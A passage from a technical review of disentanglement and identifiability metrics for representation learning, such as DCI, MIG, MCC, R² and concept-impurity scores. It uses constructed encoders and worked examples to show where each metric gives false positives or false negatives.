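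**DCI.** Suppose there are eleven factors and eleven codes, and each code has 80% of its importance for one factor and 2% for each of the other ten. Sepliarskaia and colleagues regard this encoder as modular, since each code mainly reflects one factor, but its DCI is only 0.6. Whether that is too low depends on how strictly one requires a code to reflect only one factor, since a fifth of each code's importance is for other factors. More strangely, because DCI uses entropy, the score would rise to 0.79 if that fifth were all for a single other factor. Someone who wants to change one factor without disturbing any other much might well prefer that it be spread across ten.

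Their example of a falsely high DCI has two codes and two factors. The first code has an importance of 1 for the first factor and 0 for the second, and the second code has importances of 0.01 and 0.09. The first code scores 1 and has 91% of the weight, while the second scores 0.53 and has 9%. The weighted average is 0.957, even though the encoder barely captures the second factor.

Eastwood and Williams have a good answer to this. As *Unsupervised Disentanglement with Tensor Product Representations on the Torus* (2022) explains, the weights discount codes that depend only very weakly on the factors. If an encoder has two clean codes and eight useless ones, the predictors will give the useless codes a little importance by chance, spread over the factors, and an unweighted average could then be as low as 0.2.

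They could add that a missing factor should count against informativeness, which DCI reports separately. *DCI-ES* (2022), an extension of the framework, scales the importances for each factor to add up to 1. With this scaling, the example still scores 0.96, but the two codes have almost equal weight, and each is almost entirely about its own factor. So the encoder is close to modular, and its fault is that it loses information. The example is a good reason not to report D alone, but it doesn't show that D mismeasures modularity.

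DCI scores also depend on the choice of predictor, a weakness this answer does not address. Carbonneau and colleagues computed DCI on codes of pure noise. With a lasso, disentanglement and completeness were both above 0.3, because the regression sets some weights to zero by chance and the remaining ones look like a pattern. A DCI score of 0.3 from a lasso may therefore be due to chance.

### Does MIG pass?

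Sepliarskaia and colleagues conclude that MIG passes both tests for compactness. The packed encoder shows that this conclusion does not hold for modularity. Do and Tran (2019) likewise note in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* that even when such a gap is large, the best code for a factor may also capture other factors.

Even the claim that a high MIG guarantees compactness needs qualifying. Sepliarskaia and colleagues define compactness to mean that a change in one factor should change one code. The encoder with the last digit of z1 + z2 contradicts the claim under that definition, because it has a MIG of 1 although each digit affects two codes.

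MIG can also be low for a compact encoder. In the example of the dot at the four corners of a square, suppose the encoder outputs only x + y. Sepliarskaia and colleagues say that any representation with a single code is compact, but this code carries only half of the 1 bit in each factor, so MIG is 0.5. Their proof assumes that each factor can be recovered from its code, which is a requirement about information, not compactness. A low MIG can therefore mean that several codes share a factor or that no code captures it well.

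Estimation causes further errors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) sorts the values of each code into 20 bins before computing mutual information. For the packed encoder, each bin covers five consecutive numbers, so the only information it gives about z1 is whether z1 is below 5, which is 1 bit out of 3.32. The estimated MIG is then about 0.65 instead of 1.

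The effect is larger for the codes z1¹⁵ and z2¹⁵. About 86% of the values of a fifteenth power lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so they fall into the two middle bins. If the factors also have 20 bins each, MIG comes to about 0.37, close to the 0.32 that supposedly showed SAP's inferiority. In tests by Carbonneau and colleagues, MIG and other metrics that use bins fell as the relation between factors and codes became more curved, although every code still determined its factor. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) warns that dividing by entropy can be numerically unstable for continuous factors. (By the usual formula for continuous variables, a factor spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an entropy of zero.) Correlated factors also lower MIG, which fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 in one test in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026).

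### One score for both properties

If MIG misses modularity, an obvious repair is to add a term for it. Do and Tran propose JEMMIG, which lower values improve:

JEMMIG(z_j) = H(c_best, z_j) − I(c_best; z_j) + I(c_second; z_j)

The joint entropy H(c_best, z_j) is large if the best code contains anything besides the factor. For the plain encoder, each digit gets 3.32 − 3.32 + 0 = 0 bits, a perfect score. The packed encoder gets 6.64 − 3.32 + 0 = 3.32 bits, so the formula penalizes the mixing that MIG misses. But the duplicating encoder, which has the opposite fault, gets the same score: 3.32 − 3.32 + 3.32 = 3.32 bits.

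Sepliarskaia and colleagues' replacement, 3CharM, computes a gap for each code instead of each factor. The gap is the code's mutual information with its best factor minus its mutual information with the next best. For each factor, the metric keeps the code with the largest gap. The sum of these gaps, divided by the total entropy of the factors, is 0 for the packed encoder and 1 for both the plain and the duplicating encoders. The duplicating encoder scores 1 because their definition requires only that some subset of the codes be modular, compact and informative. Carbonneau and colleagues, who call the metric DCIMIG, confirmed that a representation with four copies of every factor still scores 1.0.

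Carbonneau and colleagues recommend measuring each property separately and reporting it for each factor, because an average can hide one badly encoded factor. Of the metrics they tested, they prefer DCI with decision trees, even though it takes a lot of computing time and needs careful tuning.

### Do the metrics agree on trained models?

These flaws might matter little in practice if trained encoders don't resemble any of these constructions. The largest test uses more than 12,000 models that Locatello and colleagues trained in 2019, with six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven image datasets. They computed all five metrics for these models, along with another modularity score they call Modularity.

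Of the five metrics, all but Modularity generally ranked the models similarly. Their rankings correlated strongly on dSprites, a set of simple white shapes, and on two of its variants, but only mildly on the other datasets. BetaVAE agreed closely with FactorVAE, and MIG with DCI.

The close match between MIG and DCI is surprising, because they measure different properties. Each metric fills in a table of how strongly each code relates to each factor, then reduces the table to one number. The 2020 version of the study, with more than 14,000 models, separates these two steps. When Locatello and colleagues applied all the reductions to the same table, MIG, SAP and completeness agreed closely with one another and less well with DCI, as the theory predicts. The metrics' different ways of filling in the table had hidden this pattern. The models also rarely spread one factor over several clean codes.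 They tended to have either one code per factor or a tangle of many codes and many factors, and in those cases modularity and compactness give similar scores.

So metrics that correlate across thousands of models can still rank two of them differently. The 2020 study shows two models of coloured 3D shapes that look about equally disentangled when one varies each code and watches the picture. The first has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI of 0.77, and the second has 0.33 and 0.94. A researcher using MIG would consider the first model twice as good, while one using DCI would choose the second.

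Carbonneau and colleagues simulated this choice. They trained 36 β-VAEs, one for each combination of six penalty strengths and six numbers of codes, on pictures of cars and again on photographs of toys. They then ranked the models by each metric. Many pairs of rankings were only weakly correlated, and some were inversely correlated, even between metrics designed for the same property. Locatello and colleagues' models all had ten codes, which may partly explain why their rankings agreed more.

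Some more recent comparisons between models also reverse when MIG is used instead of DCI. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, trained six kinds of autoencoder on five datasets with three seeds each. On the 3D shapes, DIP-VAE-II had a higher DCI than β-VAE (0.867 against 0.805) but a lower MIG (0.089 against 0.169). On the photographs of toys, a standard VAE had a higher DCI than β-VAE (0.268 against 0.223) but a lower MIG (0.097 against 0.115). With so few runs, the smaller differences may be noise. The DCI of DIP-VAE-II is based on only two seeds, because unused codes made the calculation fail on the third.

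### Random seeds and later tasks

Even when a metric ranks trained models consistently, its scores can be weak evidence about the training method. In the 2019 study by Locatello and colleagues, the choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variance in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A run with a poor setting could outscore a run with a good one because of its seed. When a paper compares two methods with a few runs each, the difference in scores may therefore come mostly from the seeds.

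They also checked whether good settings carry over. They picked the setting with the best score for one seed and compared it, on another seed, with a randomly chosen model. The chosen setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time when the metric and dataset stayed the same, 62.6% when the metric changed, and 54.9% when both changed. So tuning for one metric gives only modest assurance of doing well on another.

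The main practical argument for disentanglement is that it should make later tasks easier to learn, especially from few examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to recover the factors from the codes. On dSprites and its variants, and to some extent on the 3D shapes, higher scores on every metric except Modularity correlated with higher accuracy. On the other datasets the correlation was weak or absent. Even where the correlation held, the metrics may have been measuring how much information the codes contain rather than how well they separate it.

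To measure learning from few examples, they divided the accuracy after 100 training examples by the accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with a higher ratio, although on the 3D shapes, higher DCI and MIG scores did go with some benefit for classifiers based on decision trees. A high ratio did not always mean efficient learning, because some models' codes were so uninformative that 10,000 examples gave barely better accuracy than 100.

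This is evidence against a general benefit, but the test conditions were unfavourable to disentanglement. Few of the models were well disentangled, and a classifier that sees all the codes can often undo the mixing by itself. Locatello and colleagues point to tasks that depend more directly on separate codes, such as solving visual reasoning puzzles and limiting the influence of an unrecorded sensitive attribute. Other studies found benefits in these tasks, which rely on modularity rather than compactness.

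### One word for different properties

The metrics are still in regular use. *LatentVerse* (2026), a framework for evaluating representations, reports DCI, MIG and SAP, and *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) uses DCI, FactorVAE and MIG. Reporting several metrics is sensible if readers know which property each one measures. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) names the properties, using DCI for modularity and MIG for compactness.

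Other papers confuse the two. *Structural Equation-VAE* (2025) swaps two of the DCI scores, describing disentanglement as the concentration of each factor in a single code, which is completeness, and completeness as disentanglement. *L-VAE* (2025) correctly classifies BetaVAE and FactorVAE as modularity metrics, but defines modularity as a change in a factor affecting only one code, which is compactness. The terminology makes such mistakes easy, since "disentanglement" can mean one of the three DCI scores or, as *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) notes, all three together.

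Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) use the word for something else in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They study how easily a language model can forget one subject without losing others. They trained six models on Wikipedia, varying how separate the internal representations of biology articles were from those of other articles, and then applied three methods for removing the knowledge of biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the least separated model lost about four times as much on other subjects as the most separated models under two of the methods, and 1.3 times as much under the third.

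Wybitul and colleagues call the separated models more disentangled, but they measure the distance between two clouds of points, one for each subject. Their measure doesn't involve individual codes or factors that vary within an image or text. Rotating the whole representation would leave this distance unchanged, whereas the same rotation lowers the dot encoder's MIG from 1 to 0.

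## Disentanglement: deriving a metric from a definition

The metrics in the previous section began as plausible procedures, and researchers worked out only later what they measure. They can instead define disentanglement exactly first, then derive the formula from that definition.

### Symmetries instead of factors

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) starts from changes to the world instead of a list of factors. In its example, an object on a grid can move left, right, up or down, and change colour by stepping around a colour wheel. The grid wraps around, so an object that leaves on the right reappears on the left. Any change can be undone, and two changes in a row amount to another change, so the changes form a *group*. This group splits into three subgroups: horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes.

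Let w be a state of the world, g a change, and f(w) the codes for a picture of w. The representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets three conditions:

1. Every change to the world has a matching change to the codes, so that f(g·w) = g·f(w).
2. The space of codes splits into one subspace for each subgroup.
3. Each subgroup acts on its own subspace and leaves the others alone.

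Higgins and colleagues also give a stricter, linear version, in which each matching change must be multiplication by a matrix. A single number for horizontal position fails because a step to the right adds a constant to it. On a grid N squares wide, the pair (cos 2πx/N, sin 2πx/N) passes because each step rotates it by the same angle. The linear representation of the whole grid world therefore has six codes, two for each factor.

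The subspaces don't have to line up with individual codes. In the rotated encoder for the dot, moving the dot right shifts the codes along one diagonal, and moving it up shifts them along the other. The two diagonals are separate subspaces, so the encoder is disentangled, although its MIG is 0. For the same reason, any invertible linear mixture of clean codes is disentangled, even one that mixes position with colour, which Watters and colleagues counted as a fault.

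The result also depends on the split into factors, which Higgins and colleagues assume is given. Suppose the grid is 10 by 10 and an encoder outputs x + 10y as one code and the colour as another. The encoder passes if position is a single factor but fails if x and y are separate factors, because two codes cannot contain three subspaces, one each for x, y and colour.

The definition doesn't allow some intuitive splits, such as separate subspaces for rotations about the three axes, because turning an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from the reverse order. Other splits are allowed but useless. "Move right" and "move right while changing colour" generate the same group as "move right" and "change colour", but under the first split the linear representation above is entangled, because both kinds of change turn the pair of codes for position. Higgins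 and colleagues call such splits unnatural and leave the search for natural ones to future work.

### Scoring the linear version

Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, derived a metric from the linear definition. They treat every picture as a changed version of one base picture, encode it, and undo the change in the codes. If the encoder meets the definition, all the pictures end up at the same point, so the metric measures how far the results scatter:

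D = (1/N) Σ ‖ρ(g_n)⁻¹ f(w_n) − M‖²

Here ρ(g_n) is the matrix that matches the change g_n, and M is the mean of the undone codes. Zero is a perfect score.

Suppose an object appears at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the encoder places the pictures at the matching points of a circle with radius 1. Turning each point back by its picture's angle gives (1, 0), so D is 0. If the encoder places the 180-degree picture at (−0.5, 0) instead, turning it back gives (0.5, 0), and D is about 0.047. The full metric takes the lowest value over all sets of matrices that respect the split, and adapts the measure of distance to the encoder and the data.

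Computing D requires knowing the group, how it splits, and which change links each picture to the base picture. Tonnaer and colleagues' implementation handles only rotations in a plane and other cyclic changes. It yields an upper bound on the metric, so a poor score may result from an imperfect search for matrices. Tonnaer and colleagues left out the usual disentanglement datasets because these have no clear group structure.

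On their own datasets, none of the traditional disentanglement methods scored well on D, even when they scored well on older metrics. Models trained with some labelled changes scored much better on D and also scored well on BetaVAE, FactorVAE and DCI. Their MIG and SAP scores were still low, as expected if a cyclic factor needs two codes. *GDLAM* (2026), a model that learns codes for robot actions, avoids this penalty by pooling the information in each block of codes before computing the gap.

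*Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) uses the symmetry idea as a training objective. For each action an agent can take, it penalises any change in the codes that the action should leave alone. Someone has to specify those codes in advance. *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) splits the codes into a part that rotates and a part that does not, but judges the split partly by how well a classifier does on each part. The classifier's performance shows where the information is, but not how the codes respond to a rotation.

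### Turning a sentence into a number

In *Enriching Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama give a general method that does not need a group. They write the property as a logical sentence, then replace the sentence's parts one by one.

| In the definition | In the metric |
|---|---|
| a equals b | A distance that is zero only when a = b |
| A and B | The sum of the two values |
| A or B | The smaller value |
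| For all | A maximum, sum, mean or mean square |
| There exists | The lowest value that any choice can reach |
| If A, then B | B minus A, or 0 if that is negative |

A median cannot stand for "for all", because it can be zero when some of the values are not.

Take two factors that can each be 0 or 1, and a code with these values:

| | Second factor 0 | Second factor 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First factor 0 | 1 | 3 |
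| First factor 1 | 5 | 7 |

"This code depends only on the first factor" means that, for every value of the first factor, the code is the same for all values of the second. The distances within the rows are |1 − 3| = 2 and |5 − 7| = 2, so replacing "for all" with a maximum gives a score of 2. A code that was 1 throughout the first row and 5 throughout the second would score 0.

A second code, which should depend only on the second factor, has the values 2 and 4 in the first row and 6 and 8 in the second. The two values in each column differ by 4. Modularity requires the first condition *and* the second, so the encoder's score is 2 + 4 = 6.

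Another way to state the same property is that some function of the first factor alone equals the code. The closest function of that factor outputs 2 for the first row and 6 for the second, and is off by 1 everywhere. For the second code, the closest function is off by 2, so this version of the metric gives 3 instead of 6.

Zhang and Sugiyama prove that if a metric built this way is zero, the representation has the property. The converse holds as long as the definition contains no "if ... then". Both modularity metrics are therefore zero exactly when the encoder is modular.

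One of their definitions of informativeness has the form "if ... then": if two inputs have equal codes, they have equal factors. The corresponding metric is the distance between the factors minus the distance between the codes, or 0 if that is negative. An encoder that multiplies a factor by 0.01 keeps all the information, but for factor values 0 and 1 it scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 instead of 0. This false negative results from making the metric suitable for training, because no continuous formula matches "if ... then" exactly.

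### Scores that are not perfect

The theorem covers only perfect scores, which trained encoders rarely get. For example, with the first factor fixed and the second taking ten values, one code might be 0 for five of these values and 3 for the other five, while another is 0 for nine and 4 for the tenth. The first code is better by the largest difference (3 against 4) but worse by the variance (2.25 against 1.44). Someone who worries about rare large errors would use the largest difference, while someone who cares about typical behaviour might prefer the variance.

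This reversal also appears among the encoders that Zhang and Sugiyama built by hand. One encoder rotates three factors together, and the other repeats all three factors in two parts of the representation that should each hold only one. With scores rescaled so that 1 is perfect, the rotating encoder scores slightly lower than the repeating one on a metric based on the largest error (0.22 against 0.24), but clearly higher on the one based on variance (0.80 against 0.67).

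Metrics derived from logically equivalent definitions can disagree too. The first wording in the grid example leads to the *diameter* of a set of codes, the largest distance between any two of them. The second leads to the *radius* of the smallest circle around them. These two measures can rank sets of points differently, although the paper treats them as an exception that always gives the same ranking. An equilateral triangle with sides of 1 scores better than two points 1.1 apart by diameter (1 versus 1.1) but worse by radius (0.58 versus 0.55).

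Imperfect scores are also hard to interpret on their own. Multiplying the codes in the grid by 0.1 lowers the score from 6 to 0.6. Raw distances have the same weakness as a measure of invariance. Among the constructed encoders, one with clean codes in the wrong order scored 0.74 by variance, below a random encoder's 0.78, although DCI and MIG gave the reordered codes a perfect 1. Trained VAEs on four image datasets scored between 0.91 and 0.97, but a constructed encoder that thoroughly mixes the factors scored 0.96. That comparison is rough because the codes differ in scale, but it shows that a score of 0.95 isn't evidence of modularity by itself.

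The proof also assumes that every combination of factor values is available. If only the combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur in the grid, each row and column has a single entry, so all the distances are zero and every encoder gets a perfect score. Zhang and Sugiyama list missing combinations as an open problem.

### A route through causes

Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, define each property by what would happen if someone intervened on a feature. They then look for a consequence of its definition that can be observed in data collected without intervening, and build a metric on it.

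They apply this first to classifiers that may use spurious features, such as the grass behind a dog. A feature Z is non-spurious if adding it to a picture that lacks it would produce the label. It is efficient if removing it would remove the label, so a redundant feature is inefficient. The probability that both hold is

PNS = P( Y(Z≠z) ≠ y and Y(Z=z) = y )

where Y(Z=z) is the label the picture would get if Z were set to z. Nobody can observe the same picture with and without the feature, so Wang and Jordan use a lower bound:

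PNS ≥ P(Y=y | do(Z=z)) − P(Y=y | do(Z≠z))

The notation "do" means someone sets the feature to a value rather than observing it at that value. If 95% of pictures would get the label "dog" with a dog's face added and 5% with it removed, the PNS is at least 0.90. For grass, the two percentages would be equal, so the lower bound would be 0.

A high bound guarantees a high PNS, but a low bound does not show that the feature is spurious. For example, let the label be Z XOR B, where B is a fair coin flip. The label is 1 half the time whether Z is set to 1 or 0, so the bound is 0. But the label equals Z in the half of the pictures where B = 0, so the true PNS is 0.5.

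Estimating the bound from a single dataset requires further assumptions. The labels must depend only on the picture, as they do when annotators see nothing else. The pixels may share a hidden common cause, such as the picture's overall design, but this cause must be recoverable from the pixels, and the feature must still vary once the cause is known. If every dog stands on grass and nothing else does, the last assumption fails, and Wang and Jordan's training method captures neither the dog nor the grass. IRM, by contrast, needs several environments but no model of a hidden cause.

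The PNS also depends on which pictures are in the dataset. If the dogs without a visible face have mostly turned away from the camera, annotators still label them "dog", so the face is no longer necessary for the label. Wang and Jordan therefore caution that a high PNS does not by itself guarantee good predictions on new kinds of data.

For disentanglement, they adopt Suter and colleagues' 2019 definition: different codes should capture features that do not cause one another, although the features may be correlated. This implies that the codes should have *independent support*, meaning that the range of values one code can take does not depend on the values of the others. A scatter plot of two codes should therefore fill a rectangle. Their score measures how closely the codes meet this condition, without labels for the factors.

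Suppose the dots mostly lie near the diagonal of the square but occasionally land anywhere in it. On such data, the aligned encoder wrongly fails the strict definition in the first section, which required independent codes. It passes if we require only independent support, because its codes fill a square. The rotated encoder still fails because its codes fill a diamond, where x − y has to be 0 when x + y is at its maximum.

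However, if some corners of the square are always empty, the aligned encoder fails this test too. An encoder can also pass without being disentangled. For example, given two independent digits, an encoder could output the first digit as one code and the last digit of their sum as the other. All 100 pairs of codes occur, so the support is independent, but the second code depends on both digits. Wang and Jordan prove that independent support identifies the right features only under additional conditions.

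### When factors depend on one another

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, directly allow for dependence between factors. Bananas are usually yellow and strawberries usually red, so a code for a fruit's shape carries information about its colour even if the encoder ignores colour, just as the earlier code for cat or dog carried information about the lamp. But once the shape is known, the shape code adds no further information about colour.

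Almudévar and Ortega therefore make the requirements conditional. For a factor Y and the code Z meant to describe it, they propose four:

- *Factors-invariance*: I(Z; other factors | Y) = 0. Given the shape, the shape code adds no information about colour.
- *Nuisances-invariance*: I(Z; nuisances | Y) = 0. Given the shape, it adds nothing about the background.
- *Representations-invariance*: I(Y; other codes | Z) = 0. Given the shape code, the other codes add nothing about shape.
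- *Explicitness*: I(Y; input | all codes) = 0. The codes together contain everything the picture reveals about shape.

They measure two broader properties instead of these four. A code is *sufficient* if it contains all the information about its factor that the input contains. They prove that sufficiency is equivalent to the last two conditions together. A code is *minimal* if, given the factor, it contains no further information about the input.

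Minimality implies the first two conditions but is stricter, although the paper's abstract calls the definitions equivalent. Suppose shape, colour and background are independent, colour and background are bits, and the shape code contains the shape together with colour XOR background. Given the shape, this code adds nothing about colour alone or background alone, so it meets all four conditions. But it contains an extra bit about the picture, so it is not minimal. Almudévar and Ortega prefer minimality partly because it detects such joint effects.

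Conditioning cannot help when two factors are completely dependent. If every banana is yellow and every strawberry is red, a code that captures only colour meets all the requirements for a shape code. Showing the encoder a red banana would reveal whether the code represents colour or shape, but the data contains no red bananas.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) raise a similar problem in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*. They argue that the standard disentanglement metrics are unsuitable for models that first predict human concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use them to predict a label. In a widely used set of bird photographs, the concepts are highly correlated, so a metric that treats any dependence between codes as a fault penalises accurate codes. Many of the metrics also require a single number per concept, and some require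 a way to generate new pictures from chosen concepts.

They also object that the metrics miss small impurities in continuous codes. A "has a long beak" code might be 0.91 for red birds and 0.97 for blue ones. Both round to yes, but a later layer can still extract the colour from the difference. Accuracy doesn't reveal this either. Two models they trained had almost identical accuracy on both concepts and labels, but very different correlations between their concept codes.

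Their *oracle impurity score* uses the true labels as a baseline. For k concepts, it compares two tables, one showing how well each learned concept predicts every true concept, and the other showing how well the true concepts predict one another:

OIS = 2 ‖π(learned, true) − π(true, true)‖ / k

The entries of π are AUC values, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared differences. Suppose two balanced concepts agree 90% of the time, so each true label predicts the other with an AUC of 0.9. A learned code that also reaches 0.9 adds nothing to the score. If one concept's code predicts the other concept perfectly, the AUC is 1 and the OIS is 2 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.1. The same leak between independent concepts would give 0.5. This is reasonable, since correlated concepts have less extra information to leak, but it means scores are not comparable across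 datasets with different correlations.

The oracle score evaluates one learned concept at a time, so it misses information spread across several. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues add a *niche impurity score*, which excludes the codes that correlate with a concept and tests whether the remaining codes together can still predict it. This would detect a pair like the XOR code and its companion.

### Choosing the definition

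Each of these approaches makes it clearer what a score measures, but they lead to scores for different properties. The table applies three of the definitions to encoders of two independent digits, z1 and z2, which each wrap around from 9 to 0. The first column uses the general symmetry definition with one subspace per digit.

| Encoder | Separate subspaces | Each code depends only on its own factor | Independent support |
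|---|---|---|---|
| (z1, z2) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| (z2, z1) | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| (z1, last digit of z1 + z2) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Constant | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A derivation can guarantee that a perfect score implies the stated definition, and sometimes the reverse, but it can't show that the definition is the one a user needs. Rotating the codes doesn't hurt a linear classifier trained on them, so separate subspaces are enough for someone who will train one. Someone who wants to edit a picture by changing one code needs each code to depend on one factor. The order of the codes hardly matters for this, so that user should relax the second definition to allow reordering. Both users also need a separate test of informativeness, because the constant encoder satisfies all three definitions.

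## Recovering the true factors: correlation, regression and importance scores

Disentanglement metrics compare codes with the true factors, but they don't show whether training could have found those factors. *Identifiability* theorems address this question by showing that, under certain assumptions about how the data arises, any model that perfectly fits the data recovers the true factors up to some allowed change.

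Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can distinguish independent factors from certain mixtures of them using images alone. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses extra information about each image, such as a class label or the time it was taken, and assumes that the factors are independent given this information. If the factors' distributions vary enough between labels, a model that fits the data recovers the factors, except that each may be changed nonlinearly and the results mixed linearly. This mixing is often just a reordering if, roughly, the distributions differ between labels in more than their averages.

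Three allowed changes are common:

- *Reordering and rescaling.* Each code is one factor times a constant, as in (3·z2, −z1).
- *A separate nonlinear change of each factor*, usually with reordering, as in (z1³, z2³).
- *Any invertible linear mix*, as in the rotated encoder for the dot.

Recovering the true factors up to a linear mix is a much weaker guarantee than it may sound, because each code may still blend several factors. *DSReg* (2026) discusses a theorem with this guarantee for networks that learn by predicting the codes of one observation from those of a related one, and it aims for a stronger result with one factor per code.

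### Which score fits which theorem

The most common score is the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). It pairs codes with factors one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average absolute correlation:

MCC = (1/K) max Σ_j |corr(z_j, its paired code)|

Pearson correlation reaches 1 or −1 only if the code is a straight-line function of the factor, so this MCC allows the codes to be reordered and rescaled. Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of values, so it also allows any change that preserves or reverses the order of a factor's values.

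R² is the share of a factor's variance that a regression on all the codes explains, averaged over factors. With linear regression, any invertible linear mix of the factors gets a perfect score. DCI's disentanglement score is high if each code matters for predicting only one factor, so it stays high when each factor is changed nonlinearly but falls when codes mix factors.

The table gives the exact scores when the two factors are independent and follow the same bell curve. DCI uses the sizes of linear regression weights as importances.

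| Codes | MCC (Pearson) | MCC (Spearman) | Linear R² | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3·z2, −z1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (z1³, z2³) | 0.77 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| (z1 + 0.5·z2, 0.5·z1 + z2) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 |

More data would not change any of these numbers. The rotated encoder's MCC of 0.71 is a false negative if the theorem guarantees recovery up to a linear mix, because the encoder satisfies that guarantee. Its R² of 1 is a false positive if the theorem guarantees one factor per code, which the encoder violates. If the theorem allows a nonlinear change of each factor, the Pearson MCC and linear R² scores for the cubes are false negatives.

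*DCI-ES* shows how several scores together can identify the allowed change. It adds a score, *explicitness*, which compares probes of increasing complexity and is 1 if the simplest already predicts the factors as well as any other. Suppose the simplest probe is linear and there are as many codes as factors. Perfect informativeness and explicitness then imply recovery up to an invertible linear mix. Perfect disentanglement, completeness and informativeness imply recovery up to reordering and a separate change of each factor. If all four scores are perfect, only the order and signs of the (standardised) factors can differ. The last two results require that a code has zero importance only if the probe ignores it. Importances based on average performance can break this rule, because the effect of a code that helps on some inputs and hurts on others may average out to zero.

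Some researchers do choose a score that fits what their theorem guarantees. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC where its theory guarantees recovery of individual factors and R² where it guarantees only recovery of the space they span. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues apply the same principle to comparisons between networks. They argue that a similarity measure should ignore any change that leaves the model's distribution the same.

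MCC is still the usual choice. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al.) found 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear independent component analysis and causal representation learning, two fields that try to recover hidden factors. Of these, 25 relied on MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on DCI.

### The same encoder with correlated factors

Take the codes z1 + 0.5·z2 and 0.5·z1 + z2 again, and let the factors have correlation ρ and equal variance. The correlation between each factor and its paired code is

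(1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ)

When the factors are independent, this is 1/√1.25 ≈ 0.894. When their correlation is 0.9, it is 1.45/√2.15 ≈ 0.989. The encoder is the same in both cases and mixes the factors in the same proportions. MCC is higher in the second case because the factors are so similar that a blend of the two is close to either one.

*Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) uses MCC for dependent factors and describes a score of 1 as perfect recovery. A score of exactly 1 does mean perfect recovery if there are as many codes as factors, but a score of 0.989 could come from codes in which the wrong factor makes up one third of the weight.

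Joshi and colleagues state a proposition that MCC approaches 1 for any linearly entangled encoder as the correlation approaches 1 or −1. This is too general. For the 45-degree rotation, MCC is

½ [ √((1+ρ)/2) + √((1−ρ)/2) ]

which falls from 0.707 for independent factors to about 0.60 at a correlation of 0.9, and towards 0.5 as the correlation approaches 1. In that limit the two factors become the same variable, so almost any weighted sum of them becomes a multiple of that variable. The exception is a sum whose weights cancel, such as z1 − z2. It contains only the small remaining difference between the factors, which is nearly uncorrelated with either of them.

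Their appendix derives the result for codes of the form z1 + ε·z2 and ε·z1 + z2, with ε between 0 and 1, and the result is correct for those codes. For two factors of equal variance, it also holds for other codes as the correlation approaches 1, if no code's weights add up to zero, and as the correlation approaches −1, if no code has two equal weights. Even then, MCC may not rise steadily. With ε = 0.5, it first falls to 0.866 at a correlation of −0.5, then rises towards 1 as the correlation approaches −1.

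Correlation can raise or lower MCC, so MCC scores from datasets with different correlations can't safely be compared. In the half-and-half example, linear R² stays at 1 and DCI at 0.08 for any correlation short of ±1. DCI therefore detects the mixing but barely distinguishes this encoder from a complete scramble.

### Four properties, tested on constructed encoders

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on encoders that they wrote down by hand, so that they knew what each one recovers. Some encoders copy, bend or mix the factors, others leave factors out or use more codes than factors, and one outputs random numbers. They combined these with independent factors, correlated factors, and factors that are exact functions of others. They wanted a score to have four properties:

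1. It does not depend on how correlated the factors are.
2. It is 1 if the encoder recovers every factor that varies independently, and lower if one is missing.
3. Surplus codes do not change it.
4. It is about 0 for random codes.

None of the scores had all four.

**Dropped factors.** MCC was 1 even when the encoder kept only one factor out of ten, because it averages only over the factors that have a paired code. R² fell roughly in proportion to the share of factors kept, as it should when the factors are independent. When one factor was the cube of another, dropping the cube lost no information, and R², computed here with a nonlinear regression, correctly stayed near 1.

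R² has the first property only for encoders that keep all the factors, although Joshi and colleagues credit it with that property without this restriction. Suppose z1 and z2 are normally distributed with correlation ρ, and an encoder outputs z1 and drops z2. R² is then 1 for z1 and ρ² for z2, so the average is 0.5 if the factors are independent but 0.905 if their correlation is 0.9. R² also cannot detect linear mixing, whatever the correlation, which qualifies their advice to prefer it when factors are correlated.

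The paper's results on DCI seem to contradict each other. According to a proof in the appendix, DCI's disentanglement score approaches 1 when the encoder drops factors. In the experiment, however, the score declined steadily as factors disappeared. The proof and the experiment probably use different versions of DCI. The proof uses raw importances, which are zero for a missing factor, so that factor has no weight in the score. In the version that *DCI-ES* defines, the importances for each factor add up to 1, and common decision-tree software scales them the same way. The importances for a missing factor then still add up to 1, spread over the codes by chance.

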